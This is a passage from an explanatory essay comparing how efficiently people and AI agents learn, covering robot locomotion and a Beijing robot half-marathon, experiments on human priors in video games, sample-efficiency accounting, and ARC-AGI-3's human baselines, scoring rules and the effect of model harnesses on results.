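The infant has an advantage too, because newborns already make alternating leg movements when an adult holds them upright, whereas random search starts with every weight at zero. When Mania and colleagues measured how much practice random search needed, it took an average of 142,600 attempts to reach 6,000 points on the Humanoid task. At 100 falls a day, a toddler would need almost four years to fall that many times, though not every simulated attempt ended in a fall. So the infant manages a much harder environment with fewer failures, but the two don't start from the same point.

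*How Do You Learn to Walk?* found that infants who did better on the straight-path test also walked more and fell less during play, so an easy test can predict performance in a harder environment. But the test measured a skill that these infants had already practised on varied ground, in places like the playroom. The simulated walker had practised only the test, so we can't assume that its score predicts how well it would walk elsewhere.

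### From simulation to physical robots

A controller that works in MuJoCo may fail on a physical robot even if nothing disturbs it. The simulator's values for weight, friction and motor strength are never exactly right. A real robot's sensors are noisy, their readings arrive late, and its parts wear out. Mania and colleagues warn that an agent may also learn to rely on a peculiarity of the simulator. If it does, a higher score in simulation could accompany worse performance on the robot.

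Engineers often deal with this by changing the simulated robot's weight, the floor's friction and the motors' strength from one training attempt to the next, so that the physical robot resembles one more variation. Infants get similarly varied practice without anyone arranging it. *Variety Wins* (2018) used soccer-playing robots to test whether varied practice helps with learning to walk. A 2018 review by Adolph and colleagues reports that simulated robots do better in unfamiliar settings after training on infant-like paths or in varied environments.

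Seo and colleagues trained a controller in MuJoCo Playground and ran it on a Booster T1, a physical humanoid robot. This is good evidence that training in simulation can produce a controller that works on a real machine. We can't infer from it how the robot would do on stairs, with a heavy bag or after a year of wear. Those conditions need their own tests, whether or not the controller was trained in simulation.

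### The Beijing half-marathon

A race between physical robots avoids the gap between simulation and reality. On 19 April 2026, a robot called Lightning, made by the Chinese electronics company Honor, won Beijing's half-marathon for humanoid robots in 50 minutes and 26 seconds. The men's world record was 57:20, which Jacob Kiplimo had run in Lisbon the month before. (ECNS's *Honor robots claim top 3 spots at Beijing half-marathon* (2026) gives the human record as 56:42, but the robot was faster than that too.)

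The robots and people covered the same distance under different conditions. According to The Straits Times' *China's humanoid robot race showcases robotics strides*, the human runners in Beijing used an adjacent course. The robots set off at least 30 seconds apart to avoid collisions, and their teams could change batteries at designated stations. Human runners can drink along the way, but they have no equivalent of a battery change. Kiplimo's record was also set on another course on another day, so the comparison has a smaller version of the problem with driverless cars' crash records, which companies collect on different roads.

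The robots' course had winding roads, slopes and other robots to avoid. Lightning was among the roughly 40% of entrants that navigated it on their own. People steered the rest by remote control, so a person did much of the seeing and deciding.

The fastest robot of the day was a remote-controlled Lightning, which finished in 48:19. To encourage autonomy, the organisers multiplied the times of remote-controlled robots by 1.2, which raised its time to about 57:59. As a result, it did not win, and its adjusted time was slower than the human record. The adjustment makes sense as an incentive, but at least as The Straits Times describes it, the organisers did not base the 1.2 on a measurement of how much a human operator helps.

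Some robots also needed people to rescue them. The remote-controlled Lightning crashed into a barricade less than 200 metres from the finish, and people helped it up before it crossed the line. ECNS reports that the winner fell in the final sprint and continued after staff made adjustments. The two accounts may describe the same crash, since both robots were Lightnings. If ECNS is right, the winning time includes human help. Other robots tripped over kerbs, overheated until they smoked, or veered off course when a buggy passed.

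The winning time comes from the best of 105 teams' robots. That is appropriate for a speed record, since Kiplimo is also the best of many runners, but it is a poor guide to how reliably humanoid robots run. In 2025, 21 robots started the first edition of the race, as Mukherjee (2026) recounts in *Today I learned 21 humanoid robots ran a half marathon alongside humans*, and only six finished. The winner that year took 2 hours, 40 minutes and 42 seconds. The winning robot was much faster in 2026, but to measure whether robots also became more reliable, we would need to know how many finished that year and how many did so without help.

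The result supports the claim that a humanoid robot with access to a support team and fresh batteries can now cover 21 kilometres of prepared road faster than any person has. Global Times' *Half-marathon champion robot 'Lightning' to take on record-holder 'Tiangong' in 100-meter final* (2026) reports that in August 2026 a robot called Tiangong Ultra also beat Usain Bolt's 9.58 seconds for 100 metres, running 8.86 at an indoor skating oval.

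It is harder to say how much of this speed is due to better control. An engineer on the winning team credited Lightning's 95-centimetre legs, on a body 169 centimetres tall, and its liquid cooling. The robot's body doesn't matter if the question is who is faster, but it confounds a comparison of how well its controller and a person's nervous system handle running, just as the view of the whole map did for AlphaStar.

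The race is much weaker evidence that robots now move as well as people. A toddler who trips on a kerb usually gets up without help, and can then climb stairs, step backwards around a toy and stop to pick it up. A fair test would look more like Adolph's playroom than a road race, and would count falls and rescues as well as measure distance.

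## How much of the human advantage was learned before the test began?

A teenager can learn to drive in a few dozen hours, while companies train driving systems on millions of miles of real driving and billions of miles in simulation. People seem to learn much faster than machines in this comparison, which counts the teenager's hours only from the first lesson. By then a 17-year-old has been awake for about 100,000 hours and has learned to judge distances, follow spoken instructions and guess what a child on the pavement will do next.

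We often count the driving system's practice from when its neural network has learned nothing. If we started counting after training, the system might need no practice to drive along a street it has never seen. When we count a person's practice from the first driving lesson but the system's from scratch, the difference mostly reflects where we chose to start counting.

The quantity in dispute is sample efficiency, or how little experience of an environment a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. Dorner (2021), in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, defines it for a particular task, score and algorithm:

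sample efficiency = 1 / number of samples needed to reach the score

A sample is one step of interaction with the environment, so an agent that needs half as many steps is twice as efficient. Dorner estimated that the sample efficiency of the best Atari agents doubled every 10 to 18 months. Over the same period, the most ambitious projects increased training from 39 days of play per game to nearly 48 years.

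The formula has no term for what the learner knew before the first sample. The omission matters little when we compare Atari agents that all began with untrained networks, but it matters a lot when one of the learners is a person.

### Hiding what people know

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, tried to measure how much people rely on prior knowledge. They designed a platform game in which the player has to fetch a key and take it to a door while avoiding spikes and an angry pink creature. They then redrew the game to hide one kind of cue at a time, leaving the layout and the shortest route unchanged. A different group of 120 people played each version. The instructions told them to use the arrow keys and finish as quickly as possible, but did not mention the goal.

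| Version of the game | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of key presses | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects and ladders are plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space looks like ladders and platforms | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Pictures mislead, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Empty space is disguised, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
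| Objects are plain blocks among many decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All these visual cues about objects are hidden | about 20 | about 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone went to the key before the door. When both were plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first. Turning the game on its side, so that things fell sideways, raised the average time to about three minutes, and so did reversing the arrow keys.

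Dubey and colleagues conclude that general assumptions, such as "distinct objects are worth investigating" and "things that look alike behave alike", matter more than specific knowledge about keys and ladders. The evidence for this ranking is weaker than it looks, because they hid the general cues on top of the specific ones. Turning objects into blocks multiplied the playing time by 2.4, and adding decoys multiplied it by a further 1.8. To rank the two, we would want to see the effect of each alone, which is hard to arrange. (Players can't recognise a key if they can't tell that it is an object.)

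The 20-minute average probably understates how hard the last version was. Many people gave up before finishing, and the researchers had to raise the pay from $1 to $2.25 to keep players going. Many participants said they could solve it only by memorising it.

The game was too large for the learning agents of the time, so Dubey and colleagues tested an agent on a smaller one. Forty people finished this smaller game in just under a minute, using about 3,000 actions. Another 40, who saw it with meaningless textures, needed two minutes and 6,500 actions. The agent, which had a built-in drive to explore, took about 4 million actions on either version. Hiding the visual cues therefore cut the human advantage from about 1,300-fold to about 600-fold, a big change that still left a large gap.

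In further versions of the small game, the agent was no slower when the researchers hid the meanings of objects, added decoys or disguised the empty space. But it needed nearly twice as many actions when things that behaved alike no longer looked alike. Dubey and colleagues attribute this to its type of network, which detects the same visual patterns everywhere on the screen. So the agent, though supposedly a blank slate, started with a prior built in by its designers.

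The experiment doesn't show that people without their priors would learn no faster than the agent. At the rate people acted in the small game, 4 million actions would take about 22 hours, while people finished a larger game with all the cues hidden in about 20 minutes. But those people still knew that things fall, that the left arrow moves a character left and that games have goals. When the researchers also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys, the researchers themselves struggled to finish the game, despite having played an earlier version hundreds of times. The rest of the gap could come from priors they didn't remove or from a better way of learning, and no experiment can test an adult who has neither.

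Priors can also hurt performance. In another small game, 30 people saw a robot and a princess, assumed that reaching the princess was the goal, and went straight to her. Reaching her ended the game before they found the rewards hidden elsewhere. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### Building human-like assumptions into an agent

If priors explain much of the human advantage, an agent with similar priors should learn much faster than one without them. In *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021) built such an agent, EMPA, and compared it with 300 people on 90 simple video games. Each person played six games, and 20 people played each game. The researchers showed players the objects as plain blocks and shuffled the colours between players, so nobody could recognise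 a key or a monster by its appearance.

EMPA assumes that a game consists of different kinds of objects, that objects of the same kind behave alike, and that they affect one another only on contact. It also assumes that a player wins or loses when the number of some kind of object reaches zero. It then learns the rules of a particular game by repeating three steps:

1. Compare possible sets of rules by how well they predict what has happened so far.
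2. Look for kinds of objects that have not yet touched, and plan to bring them together to see what happens.
3. Use the most probable rules to simulate sequences of actions, and choose one that leads towards winning or towards a useful experiment.

The comparison in the first step uses Bayes' rule:

p(rules | observations) ∝ p(observations | rules) × p(rules)

The last term is the prior, the probability EMPA gives a set of rules before it has seen the game. Tsividis and colleagues made it equal for every set of rules, so EMPA's prior knowledge lies in which rules it can consider. A game with ten kinds of objects has more than 10^37 possible sets of rules, but all of them describe games of this general type.

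They measured learning with a score that rewards both progress and speed:

learning efficiency = (levels won / levels in the game) × (levels won / steps taken)

A player who wins all five levels of a game in 1,000 steps scores 1 × 5/1,000, or 0.005. A player who wins two levels and takes 250,000 steps scores 0.4 × 2/250,000, which is about 1,600 times lower.

EMPA was within a factor of ten of human efficiency in 79 of the 90 games and did better than people in roughly two-thirds of them. DDQN, an improved version of DeepMind's DQN, was more than 100 times less efficient than people in 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient in 22. In the game Bait, the player has to push boxes into holes to clear a path to a key. EMPA learned it as fast as the median person, winning all five levels in under 1,000 steps. DDQN needed 250,000 steps to win the first two levels and had won no more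 after a million.

EMPA's results are good evidence that a machine can learn some new games about as fast as a person if it starts with the right assumptions. They are weaker evidence that those assumptions account for the whole difference between people and DDQN, because EMPA also explores and plans differently. When random moves replaced its deliberate exploration, EMPA failed badly in games that require a long sequence of actions, even though it still started with the same assumptions.

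DDQN was also bound to lose, because people usually finished these games within 1,000 actions, while DDQN is still moving at random by design. Tsividis and colleagues acknowledge this and say they included DDQN to measure the gap, not as a rival account of how people learn.

EMPA had two large advantages over a person. It received a list of the objects and their positions, so it didn't have to find them on a screen. It also described possible rules in the same programming language that the games' designers had used, which gave it the kinds of rules a game could have, though not the rules of any particular game. Tsividis and colleagues leave open whether the approach would work in environments that fit the agent's assumptions less well, and whether a machine could acquire such assumptions from experience alone.

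### Real, replayed and imagined experience

The games kept moving while a person watched, but paused while EMPA chose an action. Tsividis and colleagues counted the player's actions instead of the game's time steps, so a person could watch for ten seconds without adding to the count.

The choice of what to count matters more for agents that learn from the same experience repeatedly. These agents store their real steps in the environment and train on them again later. Some, such as DreamerV3, also practise on imagined steps inside a world model, a simulation that they build. Sample efficiency normally counts only the real steps.

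Atari 100k, the 26-game benchmark that Lu and colleagues used, allows an agent 100,000 actions in each game. Each action lasts four frames, so this is a little under two hours of play. The human tester who set the reference scores had about the same amount of practice on the game itself.

*EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) trained an agent within this limit. Before each action, the agent uses its world model to predict where several promising actions would lead, and examines the best of them most closely. It also re-evaluates old steps with its current model, because it may learn more from an early step once that model has improved.

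The agent reached a mean of 243% and a median of 129% of the human reference. The game-by-game scores in the same table give a mean of about 268% and a median of about 123%, so the published averages aren't exact. In 2015, DQN trained on 500 times as many frames.

The agent beat the human reference in 15 of the 26 games. Breakout and Demon Attack account for more than a third of the mean, for the same reason that Breakout dominated our earlier example. *Identifiable Token Correspondence for World Models* (2026) reports an interquartile mean for this benchmark, which limits this effect by leaving out the highest and lowest quarters of the results.

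The agent scored only about 0.1% of the human reference in Private Eye and nothing in Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a busy road. A person who sees a chicken beside a road will probably try to get it across. An agent without that idea gets no reward until it happens to reach the other side, and learning more from each real step doesn't help much if none of the steps leads to a reward.

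*Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (2026) describes imagined practice as free of real-world cost. That is true, and it matters for a robot that could break something during a real attempt. But critics of the comparison with people argue that it still counts as practice. If a chess program became strong by playing 40 million games against itself, we would surely still want to know about those games, even if someone showed that it needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and could imagine the rest.

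On simulated control tasks, Wang and colleagues' agent imagines 32 states each time it plans an action. At that rate, it would imagine 3.2 million states over 100,000 real steps, not counting the further searches on replayed steps.

People also imagine and remember things. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) suggests that the brain may use dreaming or quiet wakefulness to learn from earlier experience. Critics reply that a person replaying a memory is mostly not paying attention to the world, so the replay takes the place of new experience rather than adding to it. The brain might still run many fast simulations unconsciously, but nobody has counted them.

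I don't think there is a single correct way to count experience. An engineer with one expensive robot should count real steps. A researcher who wants to know whether people have a better way of learning should also report imagined steps, replayed steps and computation, because an agent may have needed fewer real steps by using far more of these.

### Training an agent on many tasks

So far the comparison has mostly been unfair to the machine, because a person starts with years of experience and an agent has none. Giving the agent more time in the same game doesn't fix this, because the game is too limited for it to learn anything general. An agent that has only played Breakout, for example, has had no opportunity to learn about keys, tools or other people.

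Training one network on several games is a first step. *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) reports 110.4% of the human reference on Atari 100k with a single model for all the games. STORM, an earlier method, reached 114.2% in the paper's rerun. The shared model took up less storage, but the result is no evidence that learning one game made the others easier, which we would expect for a person.

DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023) went much further in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, training an agent called AdA in a simulated three-dimensional world of simple coloured shapes. Each task has its own rules about what happens when objects meet. For example, a black sphere and a yellow pyramid might vanish when they touch and leave a purple cube. The game often hides some of the rules, so the player has to find them by experiment. The team drew tasks from a pool of 25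 billion and kept selecting those that were neither too easy nor too hard for the agent at the time.

AdA trained for 100 billion steps. Even if each step is only one frame at 30 frames a second, that is more than a century of play. After training, AdA's network stayed fixed, so it could learn only from its memory of earlier attempts at the same task.

The team compared AdA with people on 30 new handwritten tasks. Each attempt lasted 10 to 40 seconds, and players had up to 13 attempts at a task. In one task, the player has to hold a black cube that doesn't exist yet. One hidden rule creates the cube, while another destroys the objects needed to make it. AdA typically tried different combinations in the first attempts, then repeated the one that worked and became quicker at it.

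Both people and AdA improved with more attempts, and AdA's scores rose at least as steeply as people's on most tasks. Unusually, 100% on this scale was the score of a version of AdA with extra training on the test tasks. Because the human players reported lag, the team added a second chart showing each side's results relative to its own best score. This chart is fair to people with slow connections, but it can compare only how fast each side improved, not how well it played.

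The result supports the idea that an agent can learn to learn quickly. Other experiments by the team suggest that variety in training matters. Agents trained on 25 billion tasks did better than agents trained on 200 million, particularly on the tasks they found hardest, and the difference was greater for larger networks. When the training tasks were too simple, making the network larger helped less.

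People could solve a task called Spacer Tool, which requires using one object to move another, but AdA couldn't, and such situations are extremely rare in its training world. In other tasks AdA succeeded and people failed, probably because the controls were difficult. All the test tasks used the same world, shapes and types of rule as AdA's training, so "human-timescale" describes how it handled new puzzles in a world it already knew well. The people had also practised, but presumably for far less time.

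More recent work uses recordings of many commercial games. *NitroGen* (2026) describes an agent that learned to imitate players from 40,000 hours of video across more than 1,000 games. On games outside that collection, it succeeded up to 52% more often, in relative terms, than agents trained from scratch. Because this compares agents with other agents, it doesn't show how much of the gap with people remains. *Game-TARS* (2025) tested its agent on browser games that were not in its training data and on new tasks in Minecraft. Minecraft was in the training data, so only the browser games show what the agent can do in an unfamiliar game.

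### What remains after counting priors

Writers who accept most of this evidence disagree about what it means. In 2026 some of them argued that the gap in sample efficiency mostly disappears once we account for everything humans and AI systems each start with, including the size of their networks as well as their priors. Larger networks tend to need less data to reach the same accuracy. The brain has about 150 trillion connections, while a car's computer may have room for a network with only tens of billions of adjustable values. On this view, a driving system needs so many miles of training partly because its network is so small.

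A similar argument has been made about data. A 12-year-old has heard perhaps 100 million words, while a large language model trains on tens of trillions of word fragments. But the child has also had 12 years of sight, sound and touch. By one rough estimate, the child's eyes alone have taken in about 15 times as much information as the model's text contains.

Critics replied that people born blind, or both deaf and blind, grow up to be about as capable as anyone else, except at tasks that directly require the missing sense. This would be very surprising if the volume of sensory data alone explained human learning.

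In their main reply, the critics agreed that it is unfair to compare a learner driver's 30 hours of lessons with a driving system's whole training. But suppose a machine also spent the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books before its 30 hours of practice in a real car. The critics said that no known general learning algorithm would then drive as well as a person. If one could, they argued, somebody would already have used it, since this would be far easier than what the driving companies actually do.

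The other side conceded that some ideas are missing, especially about how to keep learning after training, but doubted that they would look very different from current methods. It also said the project would not be easy, because the resulting network might need much more computing power to train and might be too big to fit in a car.

I think the critics are right that unequal priors don't settle whether humans learn more efficiently than machines. Dubey and colleagues showed that people depend on their priors, and Tsividis and colleagues showed that a machine with suitable priors can learn very quickly. Neither experiment shows how much experience a machine would need to acquire such priors itself. AdA did acquire some, but it needed at least a century of experience in a world far simpler than a playroom. If a child needs only a few years to learn more useful ones, humans still have an advantage,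 but it lies in how they learn during childhood rather than in how they later learn to drive. Evolution may have supplied part of that advantage, in which case counting only the child's own experience would be an undercount too.

Nobody has succeeded at this yet, which is decent evidence that it isn't cheap and easy. It is much weaker evidence that current methods couldn't do it at all, because a company that wants to sell rides has little reason to spend money on a simulated childhood when collecting more driving data works.

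Researchers could test the proposal by giving a general learning system about 100,000 hours of varied experience that did not include controlling a car, followed by 30 hours of driving practice, and then testing it on ordinary roads or in a good simulator. They would repeat this with networks of different sizes, with less sensory data, and without the initial 100,000 hours. If the larger networks approached human performance with the same experience, this would support the view that size and priors explain the gap. If performance levelled off well below that of a learner driver, something else would have to be missing. A failure would still leave room for argument, because the initial experience might have been inadequate.

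A smaller experiment could extend Dubey and colleagues' method by hiding the same cues from people and from an agent with broad earlier training, in a game that both can finish. An agent that relies on human-like priors should slow down where people do. If the agent learned as fast as people with the cues visible but much more slowly than people with them hidden, people would have some advantage beyond the priors that the cues trigger.

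Agents of this kind now exist, because language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing before anyone tests them. They may have learned that keys open doors, and can often pick up an unfamiliar notation from one example. But they still don't explore as people do. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) measured how predictable each player's actions became as the player explored new environments. People moved from scattered key presses to focused behaviour sooner than models that reason step by step before acting, and were more focused at the end. Predictable actions aren't always good ones, but this suggests that a model can have a lot of knowledge about the world and still be worse than people at filling the gaps in that knowledge.

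It is harder to know where to start counting experience for these models. A model that solves a game in 50 actions may have learned quickly, or its training data may have included a guide to that game, or even the test itself. Tsividis and colleagues could ask each participant whether they had played the game before and exclude the results of those who had. For a model, someone has to search the training data, and the company that holds it may not allow that.

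## What happens when people and agents take the same unfamiliar test?

Researchers can avoid having to search a model's training data by writing new games after the model is trained. If they keep the games secret until they test people and agents on them, both groups face the same environment and scoring rule, and neither has practised. This is the most direct remedy for unequal environments, but it can't equalise what people and agents already know. Researchers also still have to decide which people to test and how the agent will see the game.

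### Which people should set the baseline

Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 115 human baselines used to evaluate foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and many agents. They concluded that the methods were neither rigorous enough nor documented well enough to measure reliably how much people and models differ. A claim of "super-human" performance may therefore depend on a human score that other researchers can't properly check. They offer a checklist for designing, collecting and reporting baselines, based on earlier research on measurement and AI evaluation.

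Which people to test depends on the claim. The Atari comparisons used a professional games tester, world record holders and people recruited online. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* recommends a representative sample of educated adults because it aims to compare AI systems with people in real situations, which often require knowledge learned at school or in adulthood. The people and the AI system would get the same instructions, examples, response format and tools.

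Under the proposal, researchers would give the system a percentile for each of ten mental abilities, such as memory and reasoning, showing what share of the sample it outperforms. Fewer than half of the people would score above the median on all ten, because someone who reasons well may have a poor memory. A percentile can include people who fail a task, whereas an average number of moves usually covers only those who finish.

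### Children and agents in one arena

*Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (2022) describes an early test of this kind. People and agents each move through a simulated three-dimensional arena to collect food, in tasks adapted from experiments on animals. The harder tasks involve going around an obstacle, remembering food that has gone out of sight, or using an object as a tool. The agents came from a 2019 competition whose entrants knew which objects could appear but not what the tasks would be.

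The researchers gave 40 tasks to 52 children aged 6 to 10 and compared their scores with those of 30 agents. On average the children earned 61% of the available points and the agents 34%. The two groups did about equally well at simple navigation and at choosing between rewards, but the children did better on most of the harder tasks. Both groups did badly at using tools. The agents also had trouble with a simple navigation task when the walls, floor and ceiling had odd colours, much as the Atari agents could no longer box after a colour change.

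The conditions were not quite equal. The children had twice as long for each task, watched a two-minute video about the rules and could practise the controls as often as they liked. The agents had trained in the same arena, presumably for much longer. The researchers also excluded 7 of 59 children and 24 of 54 agents for doing badly on the four easiest tasks. This probably raised the agents' average, so it can't explain the children's lead. But another 48 children never completed all 40 tasks, and those who did may have been keener or more capable than most.

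### A test made of unknown games

In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a much larger test. The foundation defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, so it wanted to measure how quickly a test-taker learns something new. According to its technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation set up a small studio that wrote 135 games.

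The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing explains the goal or what the keys do. The game waits for each move, so fast reactions don't help. Every game has at least six levels. The first is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

ARC Prize tried to limit which prior knowledge could help players. It assumed that they understand a few basic things: objects persist and collide, shapes can be symmetrical or enclosed, things fall and bounce, and some objects pursue goals. The games contain no letters, numbers or recognisable things such as flowers, and green does not mean "go". Players therefore get none of the cues that people used to go straight to the key in Dubey and colleagues' platform game.

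The foundation published 25 of the games as a demonstration. It uses 55 "semi-private" games to test commercial models and keeps another 55 for a competition. The public games are easier, and anyone can build an agent specifically for them. ARC Prize showed this by releasing a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves.

To get a human baseline, ARC Prize invited members of the public to a testing centre in San Francisco, without telling them that the test was related to AI. It did not select them for skill at puzzles. Participants received at least $115 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they completed. They had one attempt at each game but could restart the current level. Staff asked them to finish each game after 20 minutes and stopped them after 30. A total of 486 people tried 414 candidate games. About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize considered a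 game for the benchmark only if at least two of them completed every level.

### How ARC-AGI-3 scores a player

The benchmark measures action efficiency, which is how few actions a test-taker needs compared with the human baseline. Only moves that affect the game count as actions, so a model can reason for an hour between two moves without lowering its score.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* describes a rule for each completed level that amounts to:

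level score = min(1.15, (human actions / agent actions)²)

Suppose the human baseline for a level is 20 actions.

| Agent's actions | Level score |
|---|---|
| 100 | 4% |
| 40 | 25% |
| 25 | 64% |
| 20 | 100% |
| 19 | 111% |
| 18 or fewer | 115% |

An agent that takes 18 actions would get 123% without the cap. (The formula in *ARC-AGI-3* applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 132%, but the paper's text also gives 115% as the maximum.) To save money, ARC Prize stops an agent once it has used five times the baseline number of actions, so in this example an agent that hasn't finished after 100 actions gets nothing.

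Squaring penalizes slow solutions heavily. ARC Prize chose it because an agent that tries everything until something works would otherwise earn substantial credit. But it means we can't read the percentages as proportions of human ability. An agent that needs twice as many moves as a human to solve a level scores 25%.

Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1, the second 2, and so on up to 5, for a total of 15. An agent that matches the baseline on the first four levels but never completes the fifth scores 10/15, or 67%. If it completes the fifth in twice the baseline number of actions, it scores (10 + 5 × 0.25)/15, or 75%. Extra credit from one level can make up for slow play on another, but a game's score can't exceed the completed levels' share of the total weight. The final result is the average score across all the games.

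### Someone solved every game

The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that, when the benchmark appeared, the baseline for each level was the second-best result among ten players. An agent got no extra credit for beating it. ARC Prize later found at least one level where an early choice could rule out the shortest solution before the player could know. On such a level, a lucky player could set a baseline that an agent couldn't match through better reasoning alone.

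ARC Prize announced in *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* that it was replacing the second-best player with the median and raising the cap from 100% to 115%. It estimated that these changes added about half a percentage point to scores. They made little difference to the comparison at the time, because the models it had tested all scored below 1%.

The new baseline is more typical of the people who complete a level, but it leaves out everyone who fails. If five out of ten people complete a level, in 10, 12, 15, 18 and 20 actions, the old baseline would be 12 actions and the new one 15. An agent that takes 20 actions would now score 56%, up from 36%. Yet it matched the slowest finisher and did better than the five people who failed, so a typical participant did no better.

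Fourteen people played the public game bp35, and only two finished it. The baseline for its last level, which carries a fifth of the weight, is the number of actions the slower of those two took. An agent that completed the whole game in twice the baseline number of actions would score 25%, even though 12 of the 14 people didn't complete it.

Bp35 is an extreme case, but people often failed the other games too. The results in ARC Prize's table add up to 145 completions in 342 attempts at the public games, or 42%. In 15 of the 25 games, fewer than half of the players finished. In one game, all ten players finished.

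ARC Prize's statement that people can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two people solved each one. This shows that people can solve the games without special training, but not that a typical person solves all of them, or even that any one person did.

A typical person would not score 100% on ARC Prize's scale either. Ten people played the public game ft09. Four completed all six levels, one completed three, two completed two, one completed one, and two completed none. Even if each person had matched the baseline on every level they completed, their average score would have been only 46%. We can't do the same calculation for the semi-private games, because ARC Prize has published replays only for the public ones. But the semi-private games are harder, so average human scores on them may well be lower.

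These completion rates probably understate what people can do. The median unsuccessful attempt lasted 5.9 minutes, although players had at least 20. Participants earned $5 for each game they finished in a fixed session, so they had a reason to abandon a hard game and try another that might be easier. ARC Prize excluded people who rushed through games with little effort, but others may have given up on games they could have solved.

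ARC Prize kept the games that people could solve and revised or dropped the rest. That is a reasonable way to find things that people can do and machines can't, but the games are not a neutral sample of puzzles, since ARC Prize applied no similar filter in favour of AI systems. With so few testers, chance also affects which games were kept. If only one person in ten could complete a game, at least two out of ten testers would still complete it about 26% of the time.

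To compare agents with typical people, ARC Prize could report a percentile alongside its score, ranking anyone who failed a level below everyone who completed it. The current score would still be useful for comparing agents with people who had worked out the game.

### GPT-6 Astra with two kinds of memory

The best model scored 0.50% on the semi-private games in the spring of 2026. In July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on its harness, the software around a model that passes it observations, stores its notes and carries out its actions.

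The harness matters because a language model can't use its earlier reasoning unless software keeps that reasoning available. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two harnesses. With the Standard harness, the model writes its own notes, and only those notes are carried forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and to condense the conversation when it gets long.

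| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra's worst result with the Provider Adapter was far better than its best with the Standard harness. In the Provider Adapter run at maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model has worked out the rules, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize had expected action efficiency to still distinguish people from AI after models could finish the games.

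On memory, the Provider Adapter seems a closer comparison with people than the Standard harness. A person who discovers that a block slides until it hits a wall still knows this on the next move, without writing it down. The Standard harness is a bit like testing someone who forgets everything between moves except what they wrote on a notepad. The Provider Adapter is still not an exact match, because the participants had no notepad and nobody knows how closely the model's preserved reasoning resembles human memory.

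ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as a minimal interface that is the same for every company's models, and believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it. The shared interface is a good reason to use the harness for ranking models, but a weaker reason to treat 62.7% as the fair comparison with people, who did not face the same restriction. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result.

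The foundation had argued about this with OpenAI before Astra. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did much better when it retained its reasoning and condensed long conversations. With these settings, it solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on ARC Prize's leaderboard had solved any level beyond the first. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet accepted general-purpose settings that "were not developed for ARC-AGI-3" and are available to every customer. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies could make comparisons unequal, but thought this acceptable if testers clearly reported the settings and costs.

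The Decoder compared the 38.3% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored with those settings to Opus 5's 30.2%, but GPT-5.6 Sol's score was for the public games and Opus 5's was for the harder semi-private ones. Opus 5 had scored about 41% on the public games without OpenAI's settings, so GPT-5.6 Sol was not ahead on the same test.

Some harnesses add much more than memory. Researchers at Duke University built one for a few of the public games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but stayed at 0% on another game the researchers had not seen. The high score mostly shows how well the researchers' strategy suited the first game.

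ARC Prize also tried Astra in a harness that let it write and run programs. In a maze game with moving guards, Astra wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict the guards' patrols. The foundation points out that its human participants had no such tools. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* favours testing a whole system, including its built-in tools, and giving people the same tools. For this harness, people in the human baseline would need a programming environment, which would be of little use to members of the public who can't program.

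The number of actions also depends on how much a player thinks before moving. Participants earned nothing extra for saving moves, and pressing a key to see what it does is often quicker than working it out. Some people still restarted levels to find a more efficient solution. Astra could reason at length between moves. If ARC Prize charged people a few cents per move and gave them more time, they might plan more and use fewer moves, which would lower the human baseline. Without such a test, we can't tell how much of Astra's lead in action efficiency comes from learning the rules better and how much from thinking longer before each move.

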